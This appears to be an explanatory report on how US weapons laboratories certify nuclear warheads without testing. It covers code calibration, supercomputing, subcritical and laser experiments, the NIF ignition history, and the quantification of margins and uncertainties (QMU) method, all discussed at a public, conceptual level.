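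Bruce Goodwin, a senior official in the weapons programme at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, said the result was a model that could predict warhead performance across a wide range of conditions. In a summary of its achievements, the laboratory also credits its scientists with the first three-dimensional quantitative model of energy balance in an exploding weapon. Much of the work is classified, so outsiders cannot examine the explanation or the experiments that support it.

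It is also unclear how fully the solution had been built into the codes. In 2013, four years after the award, the developers said that energy flows still needed calibration. They may have meant a different problem, or the new model may have solved the physics without yet giving reliable predictions in every case. NNSA's *Science, Technology, and Engineering for Stockpile Stewardship*, an undated overview, still lists energy balance among the challenges the programme must address.

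### Ten million times more computing

Ageing and small defects can break the symmetry that the old codes relied on. Scientists then have to simulate the warhead in three dimensions, which requires much faster computers. The Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative began in 1995 or 1996 (NNSA's own documents differ) to make this possible. A computing specialist at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2000) called 100 trillion operations per second the "entry level" for full simulations of an exploding weapon. The machine the laboratory was about to receive could perform 10 trillion.

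The laboratories nevertheless went on to simulate a complete weapon in three dimensions. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Livermore, Los Alamos labs complete first 3-D simulation of full-system nuclear weapon*, the simulation calculated the yields of the primary and secondary for comparison with old tests.

Miller estimates that the laboratories' supercomputers became ten million times more capable in 30 years. Livermore's El Capitan, installed in 2024, performs more than 1.7 billion billion operations per second, over 17,000 times the entry level of 2000. NNSA had hoped for a machine of this class by 2018.

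The simulations' detail has increased much less than computing capacity. Halving the width of the cells in a three-dimensional simulation takes eight times as many cells and usually twice as many time steps, so it needs 16 times as much computing. Ten million times as much computing would therefore make the cells only about 56 times narrower (the fourth root of ten million). The actual reduction has been smaller because the laboratories have also used the extra capacity to add the third dimension, include more physics and repeat simulations with different inputs.

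Accuracy improves slowly, and NNSA set its targets accordingly. According to its summary, NNSA aimed to reduce its overall prediction error by 20% between 2006 and 2012, and the remaining error by another 20% by 2017, for a total reduction of 36%. It aimed to increase its computing power a hundredfold between 2009 and 2016.

Even the first stage of the explosion is still too complicated to simulate fully. Solid high explosive consists of small crystals in a plastic binder, and it burns in a very thin zone behind a shock wave. The National Academies describe a pioneering simulation that used about a billion cells for roughly one cubic millimetre of explosive, yet left out friction and modelled the burning only crudely. The Academies concluded that no machine of El Capitan's class could predict from basic physics alone how a solid explosive detonates.

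Simulations of complete weapons therefore still contain calibrated models of the high explosive. This is less of a problem than calibrating models of the nuclear stages, because the laboratories can detonate more explosive whenever they want to check a model in new conditions.

### The archive as a test of the codes

As the codes need less adjustment, comparing them with the old nuclear tests becomes a stricter check. Suppose a code has one adjustable setting and scientists compare its results with the yields of 20 tests. If they can change the setting for each test, they may match all 20 yields even if the physics is wrong. If they have to use the same setting every time, they can choose it using one test, and the other 19 can then reveal errors in the code.

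Miller writes that the laboratories have made much progress towards this. They now compare their codes with all the tests in a broad category of designs at once, often without significant recalibration. For instance, their codes are getting closer to matching the tests of every device that used insensitive high explosive, which is very hard to set off by accident.

Failed tests are especially valuable, because a code that reproduces only successes may be unable to predict a failure. NNSA planned a project from 2008 to 2013 to simulate selected tests that had behaved abnormally and look for physics missing from the codes. Miller says the laboratories can now explain many old anomalies and use modern simulations to study many of the faults described in the 1987 report. He does not say whether they can now reproduce the cruise missile warhead's failure in its cold test, which the designers could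 not do in 1987.

Miller concedes that no single simulation approach can yet describe the whole archive, so the laboratories still have to decide which approach suits a particular warhead. That decision should be easiest when the warhead closely resembles devices they have tested, and hardest when it falls between categories.

Charlie Nakhleh, who leads weapons physics at Los Alamos, told Gibson that a simulation that matches the historical tests gives "a very high degree of confidence" that it represents reality. This seems too strong, because scientists have known the results of these tests for decades. They keep models that agree with the results and revise those that don't, so the results can shape a code even if nobody adjusts a parameter to fit a particular test. A correct prediction made before anyone knew the result would be better evidence. Scientists can still make such predictions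 for parts of the process, in experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion.

The National Academies were also more cautious than Miller. In 2023 they wrote that the codes essential to designing the current stockpile still relied heavily on calibration and could not predict reliably outside the range of their data. They warned that a change in a weapon's design, manufacture or even age might make the codes invalid. Miller wrote two years later and may have had newer codes in mind. His claim that the codes "often" need no significant recalibration also allows for exceptions. The comparisons that could settle the matter are classified.

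### Machine learning

Machine learning brings back the problem of calibration in a new form. A neural network, the most common kind of machine-learning model, has many adjustable parameters, which a computer sets automatically so that the network's output matches a set of examples. It may then give accurate answers for similar cases without containing any explicit physics.

The laboratories' public accounts from 2025 and 2026 mostly describe machine learning as an aid to their existing work. In March 2025 Scott Doebling, who leads the computational physics division at Los Alamos, told Gibson that he expected AI to automate parts of the work, improve models and help verify and validate predictions. He added that the laboratory had to maintain its expertise in physics. A year later, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) reported that AI and supercomputing were speeding up its detailed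 models of how to make new materials. These accounts fit the National Academies' 2023 prediction that AI would probably complement physics simulations rather than replace them.

How hard a network is to validate depends on how the laboratories use it. If it suggests a new material, they can make the material and measure its properties. A "surrogate" is harder to validate. This is a network that learns from many runs of a physics code and then estimates new results much faster than the code can calculate them. Scientists can check the surrogate by comparing it with the original code on new cases, but if the code is wrong about the warhead, an accurate surrogate will reproduce the mistake. The surrogate may also be least accurate near a cliff, where results change abruptly and there may be few examples to learn from.

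A neural network trained directly on the old nuclear tests would have a different weakness: it may have thousands or millions of parameters, but only about a thousand tests to learn from, spread across many kinds of device. It could match every test in the archive and still mispredict how an aged or rebuilt warhead would perform. The National Academies expected verification and validation to become more important as the laboratories combined physics with models learned from data. They recommended that NNSA develop machine-learning methods that could provide the level of confidence its work requires.

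## Experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, 1997 to 2026

The laboratories can no longer compare their codes with a new nuclear explosion, but they can still run parts of the process and check whether the codes predict the results. Each experiment is unrealistic in some way. Engineers can implode a realistic mock-up if they replace the plutonium with a metal that cannot sustain a chain reaction, or they can use real plutonium if they make sure that any chain reaction dies out. They can also fire a projectile at a small sample, or use a laser to heat a tiny target to the temperatures inside an exploding warhead.

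In *Answers from underground* (Gibson, 2025), Joseph Martz, an engineer who joined Los Alamos in the 1980s, calls nuclear testing "the world's biggest shortcut". Designers who could test a device did not need to understand every detail of it.

Experiments on separate parts have to supply those details, and effects that appear only when several parts act together are the hardest to capture. One such effect is boosting, in which fission heats the boost gas until it fuses, and neutrons from the fusion cause more fission. No permitted experiment can reproduce that loop inside a primary.

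| Experiment | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Implosion with a substitute metal | The shape, speed and density of an imploding mock-up | Plutonium and its chain reaction |
| Subcritical experiment | How plutonium behaves when explosives compress it | A self-sustaining chain reaction and everything that follows |
| Shock test of a small sample | The pressure and density of one material | The shape of an implosion and the other parts of the device |
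| Laser or pulsed-power experiment | Matter and radiation at extreme temperatures and pressures | The size and layout of a warhead |

### Implosions with substitute metals

Weapon scientists call these implosions hydrodynamic experiments because solid metal flows like a liquid under enough pressure. The Dual-Axis Radiographic Hydrodynamic Test facility (DARHT) at Los Alamos takes X-ray pictures of them from two directions. Dense regions absorb more of the X-rays, so the pictures show where the metal is and how tightly the explosive has squeezed it. Scientists can use the code to predict a picture beforehand, then compare it with the real one.

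DARHT is above ground and, for safety reasons, cannot use plutonium. The substitute metals share only some of plutonium's properties. Scientists at Los Alamos and Livermore told GAO that this limits which questions about the stockpile they can answer. If the code predicts the mock-up's implosion correctly, its models of the explosive and of the metal's flow are probably about right. But to simulate the real device, scientists have to substitute their model of plutonium, which the experiment has not tested.

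### Shock tests of small samples

Part of the plutonium model comes from much simpler experiments. In a typical one, a gas gun fires a flat plate at a flat sample and sends a shock wave through it. Instruments measure the speed of the shock, U, and the speed of the material behind it, u. If the sample was at rest with density ρ₀, conservation of momentum and mass gives the pressure P and the new density ρ (the starting pressure is small enough to ignore):

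P = ρ₀Uu and ρ = ρ₀U/(U − u).

Copper, for example, has a density of 8,930 kilograms per cubic metre. When a shock travels through it at about 5.4 kilometres per second, the copper behind the shock moves at about 1 kilometre per second. The pressure is therefore about 48 billion pascals, or nearly half a million atmospheres, and the copper is 23% denser than before. The calculation doesn't depend on a theory of how copper behaves, so the result is a good check on any such theory.

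JASPER, a gas gun at the Nevada test site, has done this with plutonium since 2003. But each shot gives only one combination of pressure and density, and a single shock also heats the sample. A material that reaches the same density through several weaker shocks stays cooler, so its pressure is different. Scientists need a model to fill in the combinations they have not measured, and other experiments to learn how the material behaves in a curved, converging implosion.

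### Subcritical experiments

Subcritical experiments use high explosives to compress plutonium itself, in either a flat arrangement or an implosion. Chris Frankle, a physicist at Los Alamos, told Gibson that without full-scale tests, these experiments are the only source of "ground truth" on plutonium compressed by explosives.

Some fission still takes place. Suppose that each fission leads, on average, to k more. One fission at the start then leads to a total of

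1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)

fissions, as long as k is less than 1. The total is 2 if k is 0.5, 10 if k is 0.9, and 100 if k is 0.99. In each case the chain dies out. At k = 1 the reaction sustains itself, and above 1 each generation is larger than the one before.

The US interprets the zero-yield ban as allowing a subcritical experiment to produce any number of fissions, as long as k stays below 1. GAO says the experiments are compatible with the US moratorium for the same reason.

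Laboratories can stay below the threshold by making the experiment smaller, because neutrons escape more easily from a smaller piece of plutonium. If all lengths and times shrink by the same factor, the basic equations of fluid flow give the same speeds, pressures and densities as at full size. Miller writes that the laboratories study some effects of ageing in scaled experiments because the relevant equations allow it. But the burning zone in the explosive keeps its thickness and the crystals in the metal keep their size, so the laboratories still rely on a computer code to predict full-size behaviour from the small-scale results.

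The hydronuclear tests the United States carried out during the 1958 to 1961 moratorium barely crossed the threshold. According to Miller, none released more energy than four-tenths of a pound of high explosive. He thinks subcritical experiments with good instruments are worth much more than those tests.

The threshold is precise in theory but hard to enforce, because a distant seismometer may not register an experiment just above it or just below it. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Conducts 34th Subcritical Nuclear Experiment* says that outsiders may be unable to detect activity at such low yields without inspecting the site, and the treaty does not provide for inspections until it enters into force. China and Russia are also active at their old test sites.

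### Thirty-four experiments in 27 years

The experiments take place in tunnels almost 1,000 feet under the Nevada desert. Workers drilled the first shafts in 1968 for a nuclear test that the laboratories cancelled, and a different test took place there in 1990. After the moratorium began, Ron Cosimi, an engineer who had directed underground tests for Los Alamos, suggested using the site for a new kind of experiment. The complex, formerly U1a, has been called PULSE since 2024. According to NNSS, as the Nevada site is known, PULSE is the only place in the country where scientists can do subcritical experiments with weapon-relevant amounts of plutonium.

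At first, each experiment used up its own alcove, which workers then sealed and filled with grout. Now the scientists set off the explosive inside a steel vessel in a reusable room, then entomb the vessel at the end of a tunnel. A pair of X-ray machines called Cygnus takes pictures through the vessel. The laboratories installed Cygnus in 2003 for a single experiment and are still using it.

By August 2023, GAO had counted 33 subcritical experiments since 1997. NNSA (2024) announced another on 14 May 2024, the first in a series called Nimble, which brought the total to 34. The average is about five experiments every four years. Each one can take more than five years to prepare and carry out, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Chronology of a subcrit* (2025). A council from the laboratories and the Nevada site usually schedules experiments five to ten years ahead.

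NNSA reported that the May 2024 experiment "performed as predicted". Outsiders cannot tell from this phrase how precise the prediction was, or whether a wrong code could easily have produced the same prediction.

### Scorpius and Zeus

Existing equipment cannot photograph plutonium at the end of the implosion, when it is densest. The X-rays from Cygnus are too weak, and DARHT can photograph this stage only with substitute metals. The weapons agency and the laboratories identified this gap in 2014, and the JASON advisory group confirmed it in 2016.

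NNSA is building two instruments in the tunnels to fill the gap. Scorpius is an electron accelerator about 400 feet long. It will fire four pulses of electrons in quick succession and turn them into X-rays, producing four pictures of a single implosion. One picture can show whether the plutonium has the predicted shape at one moment, but a code could predict that shape correctly and still be wrong about the motion before and after it. An accidental match is less likely across four pictures.

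Zeus will measure the chain reaction by sending a burst of neutrons into the plutonium as it implodes. The neutrons will set off extra fissions, which emit gamma rays, and a wall of detectors about nine square metres in area will record the signal. The faster the signal fades, the further the plutonium is from sustaining a reaction. Scientists should be able to use Zeus to measure how close k in the formula above comes to 1, which they cannot read directly from an X-ray picture.

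Neither instrument will show what happens beyond the threshold. If a code correctly predicts the shape of the plutonium and the fading of the signal, that will support its model of how a primary starts, but it will be much weaker evidence about boosting or the secondary.

Both instruments are late and over budget. The table compares GAO's 2023 figures with those in its *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2026), which come from the fiscal year 2026 budget request.

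| Project | Cost and completion in 2023 report | Cost and completion in 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Scorpius instrument | $1.8 billion, fiscal 2030 | $2.2 billion, fiscal 2033 |
| Tunnels and utilities for Scorpius | $610 million, fiscal 2027 | $876 million, fiscal 2030 |
| Tunnels and other facilities for Zeus | $50–126 million, fiscal 2026 | $233 million, fiscal 2030 |

The three projects now add up to about $3.3 billion. This does not include the Zeus instrument itself, which NNSA expected in 2023 to cost another $70 million.

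Some of the causes were ordinary. In February 2022 NNSA discovered that Zeus no longer fit in its tunnel. Designers had changed the instrument, and nobody was responsible for checking that it would still fit. GAO's *Nuclear Security Enterprise*, published in February 2026, explains that the first Scorpius budget left out some necessary work, including part of the integration and testing. NNSA also cut the project's funding by $125 million in fiscal year 2025 to pay for higher priorities.

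Scorpius was itself difficult to test in advance. The Department of Energy normally does not approve the budget for a project of this size until its new technologies have been demonstrated at an advanced stage of development. The project team said it could not do this without building essentially the whole accelerator. In 2020 the head of NNSA agreed to accept a less complete demonstration.

In 2023 NNSA wanted both kinds of measurement by 2030, partly to finish assessing a replacement warhead called the W87-1. The pictures from Scorpius will now probably come about three years after that. The laboratories will have to either wait for them or finish the assessment with the older evidence.

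### Lasers and pulsed power

No chemical explosive can heat matter to the temperatures of a nuclear explosion, but two machines can get much closer by concentrating energy on a very small target. The National Ignition Facility (NIF) at Livermore uses 192 laser beams. Sandia's Z machine releases stored electricity in a pulse of millions of amperes, which creates a magnetic field that crushes the target or drives a plate into it.

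Scientists use these machines to measure how materials respond to extreme pressure and how radiation moves through hot matter. According to Miller, NIF has improved models of materials, including nuclear materials, in conditions that instruments could not measure in a nuclear test.

The main limitation of these experiments is their scale. A target is usually millimetres or centimetres in size, and a laser or electric current supplies the energy that a primary would get from fission. A good match between experiment and simulation supports the code's model of a material or of radiation, but does not show that the code correctly predicts the state of a warhead.

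The machines are also ageing. NIF is nearly 20 years old and Z nearly 30. GAO reports that both need refurbishment to reduce the risk of a catastrophic failure, at an estimated cost of $302 million for NIF and $118 million for Z through about 2031. NNSA has started planning a successor but has not decided whether it will use lasers or pulsed power.

### The attempt at ignition, 2009 to 2012

NIF is also the best public example of weapon scientists using their codes to predict something nobody had done before. Its most ambitious goal was ignition, in which a capsule of hydrogen fuel heats itself through fusion. At NIF, ignition usually means that the fusion releases more energy than the laser delivers to the target.

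The capsule is about two millimetres across and contains a frozen layer of two heavy forms of hydrogen, deuterium and tritium. It sits in a small metal cylinder. The laser beams heat the inside of the cylinder, which gives off X-rays. The X-rays blast away the capsule's outer layer, and the recoil drives the rest inwards. If the fuel in the centre becomes hot and dense enough, it starts to fuse, and some of the energy heats the surrounding fuel until that fuses too.

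This self-heating creates a cliff. *Quantifying "Cliffs" in Design Space* (Katz, 2018) illustrates it with a simplified model of a flammable gas. A spark starts a reaction, and the heat it releases speeds the reaction up, but the hot region also expands, which cools and dilutes it. The reaction rate depends on the temperature T through the factor exp(−E/T). With E set to 10, as in Katz's calculation, raising T from 1 to 1.1 makes this factor about two and a half times as large. If the gas starts slightly too cool, the reaction fizzles out and releases almost no energy, but if it starts slightly hotter, nearly all the gas burns.

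Katz found that errors in the model's other parameters hardly change the result far from the cliff but change it a lot near the cliff, where the result is also sensitive to parameters that the designer may not know about. Katz cites laser-fusion capsules as a well-known example of a design with a steep cliff.

In 1997 a National Academies report judged that "the achievement of ignition appears likely". Miller writes that its authors privately put the chance at 50%. His source is a personal communication from John Lindl, a leading fusion scientist at Livermore, so the evidence is second-hand and appeared 28 years later. If his account is right, the report was more confident than its authors were.

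Expectations had risen by the time the laser was completed in 2009. The National Ignition Campaign aimed to achieve ignition by the end of September 2012, and simulations of its chosen design predicted more than 10 megajoules of fusion energy from a laser pulse of less than 2 megajoules. The designers had calculated the design's margin with the same simulation codes, so any error in the codes could make the margin look larger than it was.

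The campaign ended without ignition. Its best shots released about 2 kilojoules of fusion energy, roughly a thousandth of the laser energy and several thousand times less than the design was supposed to produce. The codes were more accurate than this shortfall suggests. The pressure in the centre of the fuel reached about a third to a half of what ignition required, but yield falls so steeply below the ignition threshold that an error of that size eliminated almost all of it.

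### What the predictions had missed

Several things had gone wrong. The X-rays drove the capsule less strongly than the codes had predicted, so it imploded too slowly. They also pushed harder on some sides than on others, which left the fuel lopsided. Small flaws in the capsule grew faster than expected, and material from its shell mixed into the fuel and cooled it. One source of these flaws was the extremely thin plastic membrane that held the capsule in place, which disturbed the implosion more than the designers had expected.

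Scientists responded to the weak X-rays partly by reducing the laser power in their simulations until the timing of the calculated implosion matched that of the measured one. This made the simulations more useful for planning the next shot, but it did not explain where the missing energy had gone.

At least part of the error came from what the simulations left out rather than from the codes' equations. Later three-dimensional simulations that included the membrane and the uneven X-rays came much closer to the experimental results. A simulation cannot show the effect of a disturbance that its users leave out because they think it is too small to matter. The experiments revealed this mistake, which verification and validation of the code's existing models might not have caught.

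### Ignition in 2022 and later records

After 2012, a team led by Omar Hurricane, who had led the work on the energy balance problem in nuclear tests, took a more cautious approach. They changed the laser pulse so that flaws in the capsule would grow more slowly, though this compressed the fuel less. The yield rose about tenfold, to some 26 kilojoules. Over the following years Livermore switched to diamond capsules, made better use of the laser's energy and improved the symmetry of the implosion.

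In August 2021 a shot released about 1.3 megajoules, close to ignition by the energy definition. When scientists tried to repeat it with nominally the same design, they got at most about half as much energy, because of small differences between capsules and laser pulses. Such sensitivity is expected near the ignition threshold, and it meant that scientists could predict little about the next shot from one good result.

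The team then used a slightly thicker capsule and about 8% more laser energy. They achieved ignition on 5 December 2022, and later shots produced much more energy, according to Livermore's published figures.

| Date | Laser energy in (megajoules) | Fusion energy out (megajoules) | Out divided by in |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| December 2022 | 2.05 | 3.15 | 1.5 |
| July 2023 | 2.05 | 3.88 | 1.9 |
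| February 2024 | 2.2 | 5.2 | 2.4 |
| April 2025 | 2.08 | 8.6 | 4.1 |

The input energy is only the laser light that reaches the target. The laser draws around 300 megajoules of electricity for each shot, so the facility as a whole is still far from producing net energy.

Livermore scientists also made a successful forecast. Before the December 2022 shot, they used machine learning to combine many simulations with measurements from earlier shots, and estimated that the new design had a better than 70% chance of ignition. One success cannot show that the 70% was accurate, but the forecast was much better than the one for the 2009 to 2012 campaign. By 2022 the scientists had data from very similar shots, including the disappointing repeats, which showed how much results could vary.

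### How much this says about warheads

Miller, who once ran the programme that built NIF, argues that ignition gives confidence in stockpile stewardship because both efforts combine simulation, experiments and materials science to solve problems in which many processes interact. He also points out that the first shot in which fusion became the main source of heating used 1.93 megajoules, slightly more than the 1.8 megajoules that planners had allowed for in the 1990s. Part of this agreement may be luck, since the successful capsules differed considerably from the 2009 design.

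The history supports a narrower conclusion than Miller's. Given another ten years and many more shots, the scientists could find out why their predictions had failed and correct them. But the codes were wrong the first time they predicted conditions that nobody had reached, so the history does not show that such first predictions can be trusted. The laboratories cannot correct their predictions about a complete warhead in the same way, because they can't explode one.

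But warheads start from a much better position than the capsules did. Every warhead type in the stockpile descends from designs that worked in nuclear tests, whereas in 2009 no laser-driven capsule had ever ignited. Warhead designers can also often move further from the cliff, for instance by adjusting the boost gas, but the laser's limited energy forced the capsule designers to work close to it. If Katz is right about behaviour far from a cliff, a code with errors like those of 2009 might still correctly predict that a warhead with a large margin will work.

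This is more reassuring the more similar a warhead is to the ones that worked. Miller says the stewardship approach is valid as long as changes are well grounded in the old test data and the margins are sufficient. He adds that the laboratories are just beginning to consider designs that differ in some details from anything they tested but remain within a well-tested range. The failed forecast of 2009 is a more relevant warning for those designs than for old ones that engineers have only refurbished.

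## Comparing margin with uncertainty, 2001 to 2009

A margin protects a warhead against errors in the codes only if it is larger than those errors. By the end of the 1990s the laboratories had spent years improving their codes and experiments, but they had no agreed way to compare margins with errors. Eardley and colleagues, who reviewed the subject for the JASON advisory group, recalled that many outsiders had seen the research as "a giant sandbox" with little connection to the warheads. According to GAO, an advisory committee told NNSA in 2002 that the laboratories' process for certifying warheads was ill defined and unevenly applied.

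Los Alamos and Livermore began developing a common method, quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU), in 2001. Designers had long estimated margins and were already charting performance cliffs. QMU also required them to quantify their uncertainty for every critical step of the explosion. By January 2009, NNSA was calling QMU its principal technique for assessing and certifying the stockpile.

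### Gates and the watch list

Two senior managers, one from each laboratory, set out the method in *National Certification Methodology for the Nuclear Weapons Stockpile*, a 2003 paper that they released three years later (Goodwin and Juzaitis, 2006). Experts first mark the critical events in order on a timeline of the explosion. For each event, they choose a physical quantity and decide what range of values would let the weapon meet its requirements. This range is called a "performance gate", and performance often drops sharply beyond its edge. The experts then estimate the margin, M, between the warhead's operating range and the edge of the gate, and the uncertainty, U, in the position of both. Goodwin and Juzaitis call M/U the "confidence ratio" and require it to be greater than 1 at every gate.

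Los Alamos followed the timeline in this way. Livermore started from possible problems, such as cracked explosive, corroded metal or a change in manufacturing, and asked how each would affect the explosion. Both approaches produce a "watch list" of the items that matter most, but someone who follows the timeline could overlook a slow chemical change in storage, and someone who starts from known defects could overlook a step that has never gone wrong.

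*Overview*, the first chapter of the National Research Council's evaluation of QMU, uses a detonator as a simple example. Congress requested the evaluation, and a committee carried it out in 2007 and 2008. Suppose tests show that a type of detonator needs 100 volts, give or take 5, and that the firing system delivers 150 volts, give or take 10. The margin (M) is 50 volts and the uncertainties (U) add up to 15 volts, so M/U is 3.3. Even if the firing system delivered only 140 volts and the detonator needed 105, there would be 35 volts to spare.

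Engineers can find a detonator's threshold by testing many detonators. The laboratories could not do this for most gates in the nuclear package, and the United States had rarely conducted nuclear tests close to a threshold. The laboratories therefore had to use the codes to estimate both where the threshold was and how far the warhead was from it.

The ratios helped managers decide what to work on. If M/U is low at one gate, the laboratory can increase the margin or do research to reduce the uncertainty. If the ratio falls as the boost gas ages, designers can work out when to replace the gas. The National Research Council's *QMU and the Annual Assessment Review* describes how Los Alamos applied the method to the primary of the W88, a submarine warhead that had a small margin because its designers had wanted a high yield for its weight. The analysis led to two design changes that Los Alamos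 expected to increase the margin. It also helped the laboratory close an investigation that had been open for nine years.

Eardley and colleagues warned that a change made to increase the margin may also increase the uncertainty, because the laboratories cannot check the altered device in a nuclear test. The ratio of margin to uncertainty can then fall even though the margin has grown. For example, if M rises from 30 to 40 units and U rises from 10 to 16, the ratio falls from 3 to 2.5.

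### Why ordinary error analysis fails near a cliff

Engineers normally estimate the effect of an error from the slope of a curve. If an output R depends on an input x, a small error δx in the input changes the output by about

δR = (∂R/∂x) δx,

where ∂R/∂x is the slope, or the change in R for each unit of change in x. If several inputs have independent errors, engineers usually square their effects, add the squares and take the square root.

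Eardley and colleagues used a petrol engine to explain why this is not enough. Let R be the energy released when fuel burns in a cylinder, and x the energy of the spark. Suppose the expected spark is 50 millijoules and releases 1,000 joules from the fuel, and the slope of R with respect to x at this point is 1 joule per millijoule. If the spark is 10 millijoules too weak, the formula predicts a loss of 10 joules, or 1%. If an independent error in the fuel mixture could reduce the output by another 20 joules, the combined error is √(10² + 20²), or about 22 joules.

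Now suppose the fuel does not ignite if the spark is below 20 millijoules. According to the formula, a spark that is 31 millijoules too weak should reduce the output by 31 joules, but the cylinder does not fire and all 1,000 joules are lost. The slope at 50 millijoules contains no information about the cliff at 20. At the cliff, the slope may be almost vertical, so it cannot be used to predict the output elsewhere.

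Once the fuel has ignited, the energy released barely depends on the strength of the spark. Engineers can therefore treat ignition as a gate and check only whether the spark is strong enough to ignite the fuel. Eardley and colleagues wanted the laboratories to check this simplification for each gate, because a warhead that only just passes one may reach the next in a weaker state. Laboratories usually simulated the primary and the secondary separately, so variations in the first calculation carried over to the second only if a designer added them.

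Close to a cliff, the result may also depend on tiny differences that nobody can control, as the weather does. Eardley and colleagues did not know how much this applied to warheads, because the United States had never run a long series of identical tests. If it did, even perfect knowledge of the physics would not make a warhead perfectly reliable. They suggested making very small changes in the simulations to see whether the effects grew. Laboratory staff had told them that simulations become chaotic as they approach a cliff, which makes chaos a useful warning sign.

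### What a ratio of two means

The meaning of M/U depends on how the laboratories define M and U. Eardley and colleagues subtract the uncertainty when they calculate the margin:

M = x0 − U − xth,

where x0 is the expected value and xth is the threshold. In the engine, x0 is 50 millijoules and xth is 20. If U is 10 millijoules, M is 20 and M/U is 2.

Suppose that U is one standard deviation and that the errors follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. The engine fails only if the spark is at least 30 millijoules (three standard deviations) weaker than expected, so it works about 99.87% of the time.

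Under the other common definition, M = x0 − xth, the same engine has a ratio of 3. An engine with a ratio of 2 under this definition has an expected spark of only 40 millijoules. It works 97.7% of the time, so it fails about once in 44 attempts, compared with once in 740 for the engine with a ratio of 3.

The shape of the distribution matters even more. A Lorentzian distribution also has a single central peak, but large errors are much more common. Half of all errors are smaller than a value called the half-width. If U is the half-width, the probability that the engine with the 50-millijoule spark fails is

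1/2 − arctan(3)/π ≈ 10.2%.

The table shows how often a device with M/U = 2 works under each set of assumptions.

| Meaning of U | If M = x0 − U − xth | If M = x0 − xth |
|---|---|---|
| The largest possible error | 100% | 100% |
| One standard deviation of a normal distribution | 99.87% | 97.7% |
| The half-width of a Lorentzian distribution | 89.8% | 85.2% |

Eardley and colleagues reported that most of the failure modes the laboratories had studied had ratios of margin to uncertainty between 2 and 10. Under their definition, a ratio of 10 makes failure practically impossible if errors follow a normal distribution, but the device would still fail 2.9% of the time if they follow a Lorentzian distribution.

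The Lorentzian is an extreme example, and nobody had shown that warheads behave like this. But there were too few tests to establish the shape of the distribution, so nobody could rule out large errors from the data. Eardley and colleagues compared these large errors to the everyday chance that something is broken. Aircraft makers have made such failures extremely rare in critical systems through cautious design, backup systems and long experience. The laboratories also design cautiously, but they have no comparable record of complete warheads in operation.

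Goodwin and Juzaitis seem to have treated U as the largest possible error. Wallstrom (2013), in *On the application of McDiarmid's inequality to complex systems*, reads their method this way and points out that any M/U above 1 then formally means a failure probability of zero. This is very demanding, because the laboratory has to be sure that no error could exceed U. The National Research Council's *Use of the QMU Methodology* notes that the laboratories estimate U with the same imperfect tools they use for everything else. The laboratories knew this and wanted M/U to be "significantly" greater than 1. GAO pointed out that the 2003 paper did not define "significantly".

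The laboratories defined uncertainty (U) differently. In the 2007 annual assessment, Los Alamos used two standard deviations while Livermore and Sandia used one, according to the National Research Council's *Comparison and Contrast of the Use of QMU*. A margin of four standard deviations would have given a margin-to-uncertainty ratio of 2 at Los Alamos and 4 at Livermore. The two laboratories also used different criteria for the minimum primary yield, which marks the edge of the most important cliff. Los Alamos defined it by whether the total yield exceeded 80%, and Livermore by whether it exceeded 90%. The council's committee called such inconsistencies unnecessary and confusing, especially when the laboratories reported their results to outsiders.

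### Confidence and reliability

The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* quotes Strategic Command's definition of reliability as the probability that a warhead detonates at its target under given conditions, leaving out enemy action. Confidence is how sure someone is of a claim, such as that at least 95% of the warheads would work. Eardley and colleagues complained that people working on QMU sometimes used the two words interchangeably. They thought that the laboratories could express reliability as a number, but that the president and the secretary of energy needed confidence, which no single ratio could provide.

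The National Research Council committee illustrated the difference with two imaginary stockpiles. In the first, manufacturing standards are loose, and tests and analysis show that 10% of the devices will fail. In the second, the devices are so similar that either all will work or all will fail, and gaps in scientists' knowledge of the materials leave a 10% chance that all will fail.

A device from either stockpile has a 90% chance of working. Using two devices from the loosely manufactured stockpile raises the chance that at least one works to 99%, but with the identical devices the chance stays at 90% however many are used. Better manufacturing would help the loosely manufactured stockpile, but only better knowledge of the materials or a change of design could resolve the doubt about the identical devices.

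Shared failure is an especially important danger for the nuclear package, because if the codes are wrong about the physics, the error may affect every warhead of the same type. The reliability figures for whole weapons, in which the nuclear package counts as 1.0, do not reflect this risk. In *Ideas Underlying Quantification of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)*, Pilch, Trucano and Helton (2006) noted that the annual assessment reported reliability without meaningful confidence limits, and that policy did not require any. They thought the laboratories should reconsider this.

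Pilch and colleagues, two of whom worked at Sandia, wanted to keep variation between devices separate from lack of knowledge. The National Research Council recommended that the laboratories consider the same approach, which risk analysts call "probability of frequency". The frequency is the share of devices that work, and the probability is how sure the analysts are of that share. The analysts choose one possible set of values for what they do not know, such as the strength of a material, and simulate many devices with normal manufacturing differences. They then repeat the simulations with other possible values.

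Sandia later used this method for its own components. Lisa Miller's *An Overview of QMU at Sandia* (2015) gives an example of a component whose output must be at least 9 units. The best estimate is that 99.5% of components produce more than 9.35, which leaves a margin of 0.35. But Sandia can be 95% confident only that 99.5% of them produce more than 8.97. The uncertainty is the difference between the two figures, 0.38, so the ratio of margin to uncertainty is 0.92. The component probably meets its requirement, but Sandia cannot claim this with 95% confidence.

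Measuring how far each device is from its limit can also greatly reduce the number of tests needed. Engineers who record only success or failure need 299 successes in a row to show, at 95% confidence, that fewer than 1% of devices fail. In another of Lisa Miller's examples, engineers who measure the margin have an 80% chance of showing this with 13 samples if the component's margin is fairly large, but need 110 samples if the margin is a quarter of that size. Such small samples are enough only if the engineers assume a shape for the distribution of the measurements. Los Alamos and Livermore cannot use this method on complete nuclear packages, because they cannot test even 13 of them.

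### Combining the uncertainties

A gate usually has several sources of uncertainty, and the rule for combining them can decide whether a warhead passes. Suppose the margin is 6 units and two sources contribute uncertainties of 3 and 4 units. If the errors are independent, taking the square root of the sum of their squares gives a U of 5 and an M/U of 1.2. Adding them gives a U of 7 and an M/U of 0.86. Adding is more cautious and is the right choice if one mistake could cause both errors.

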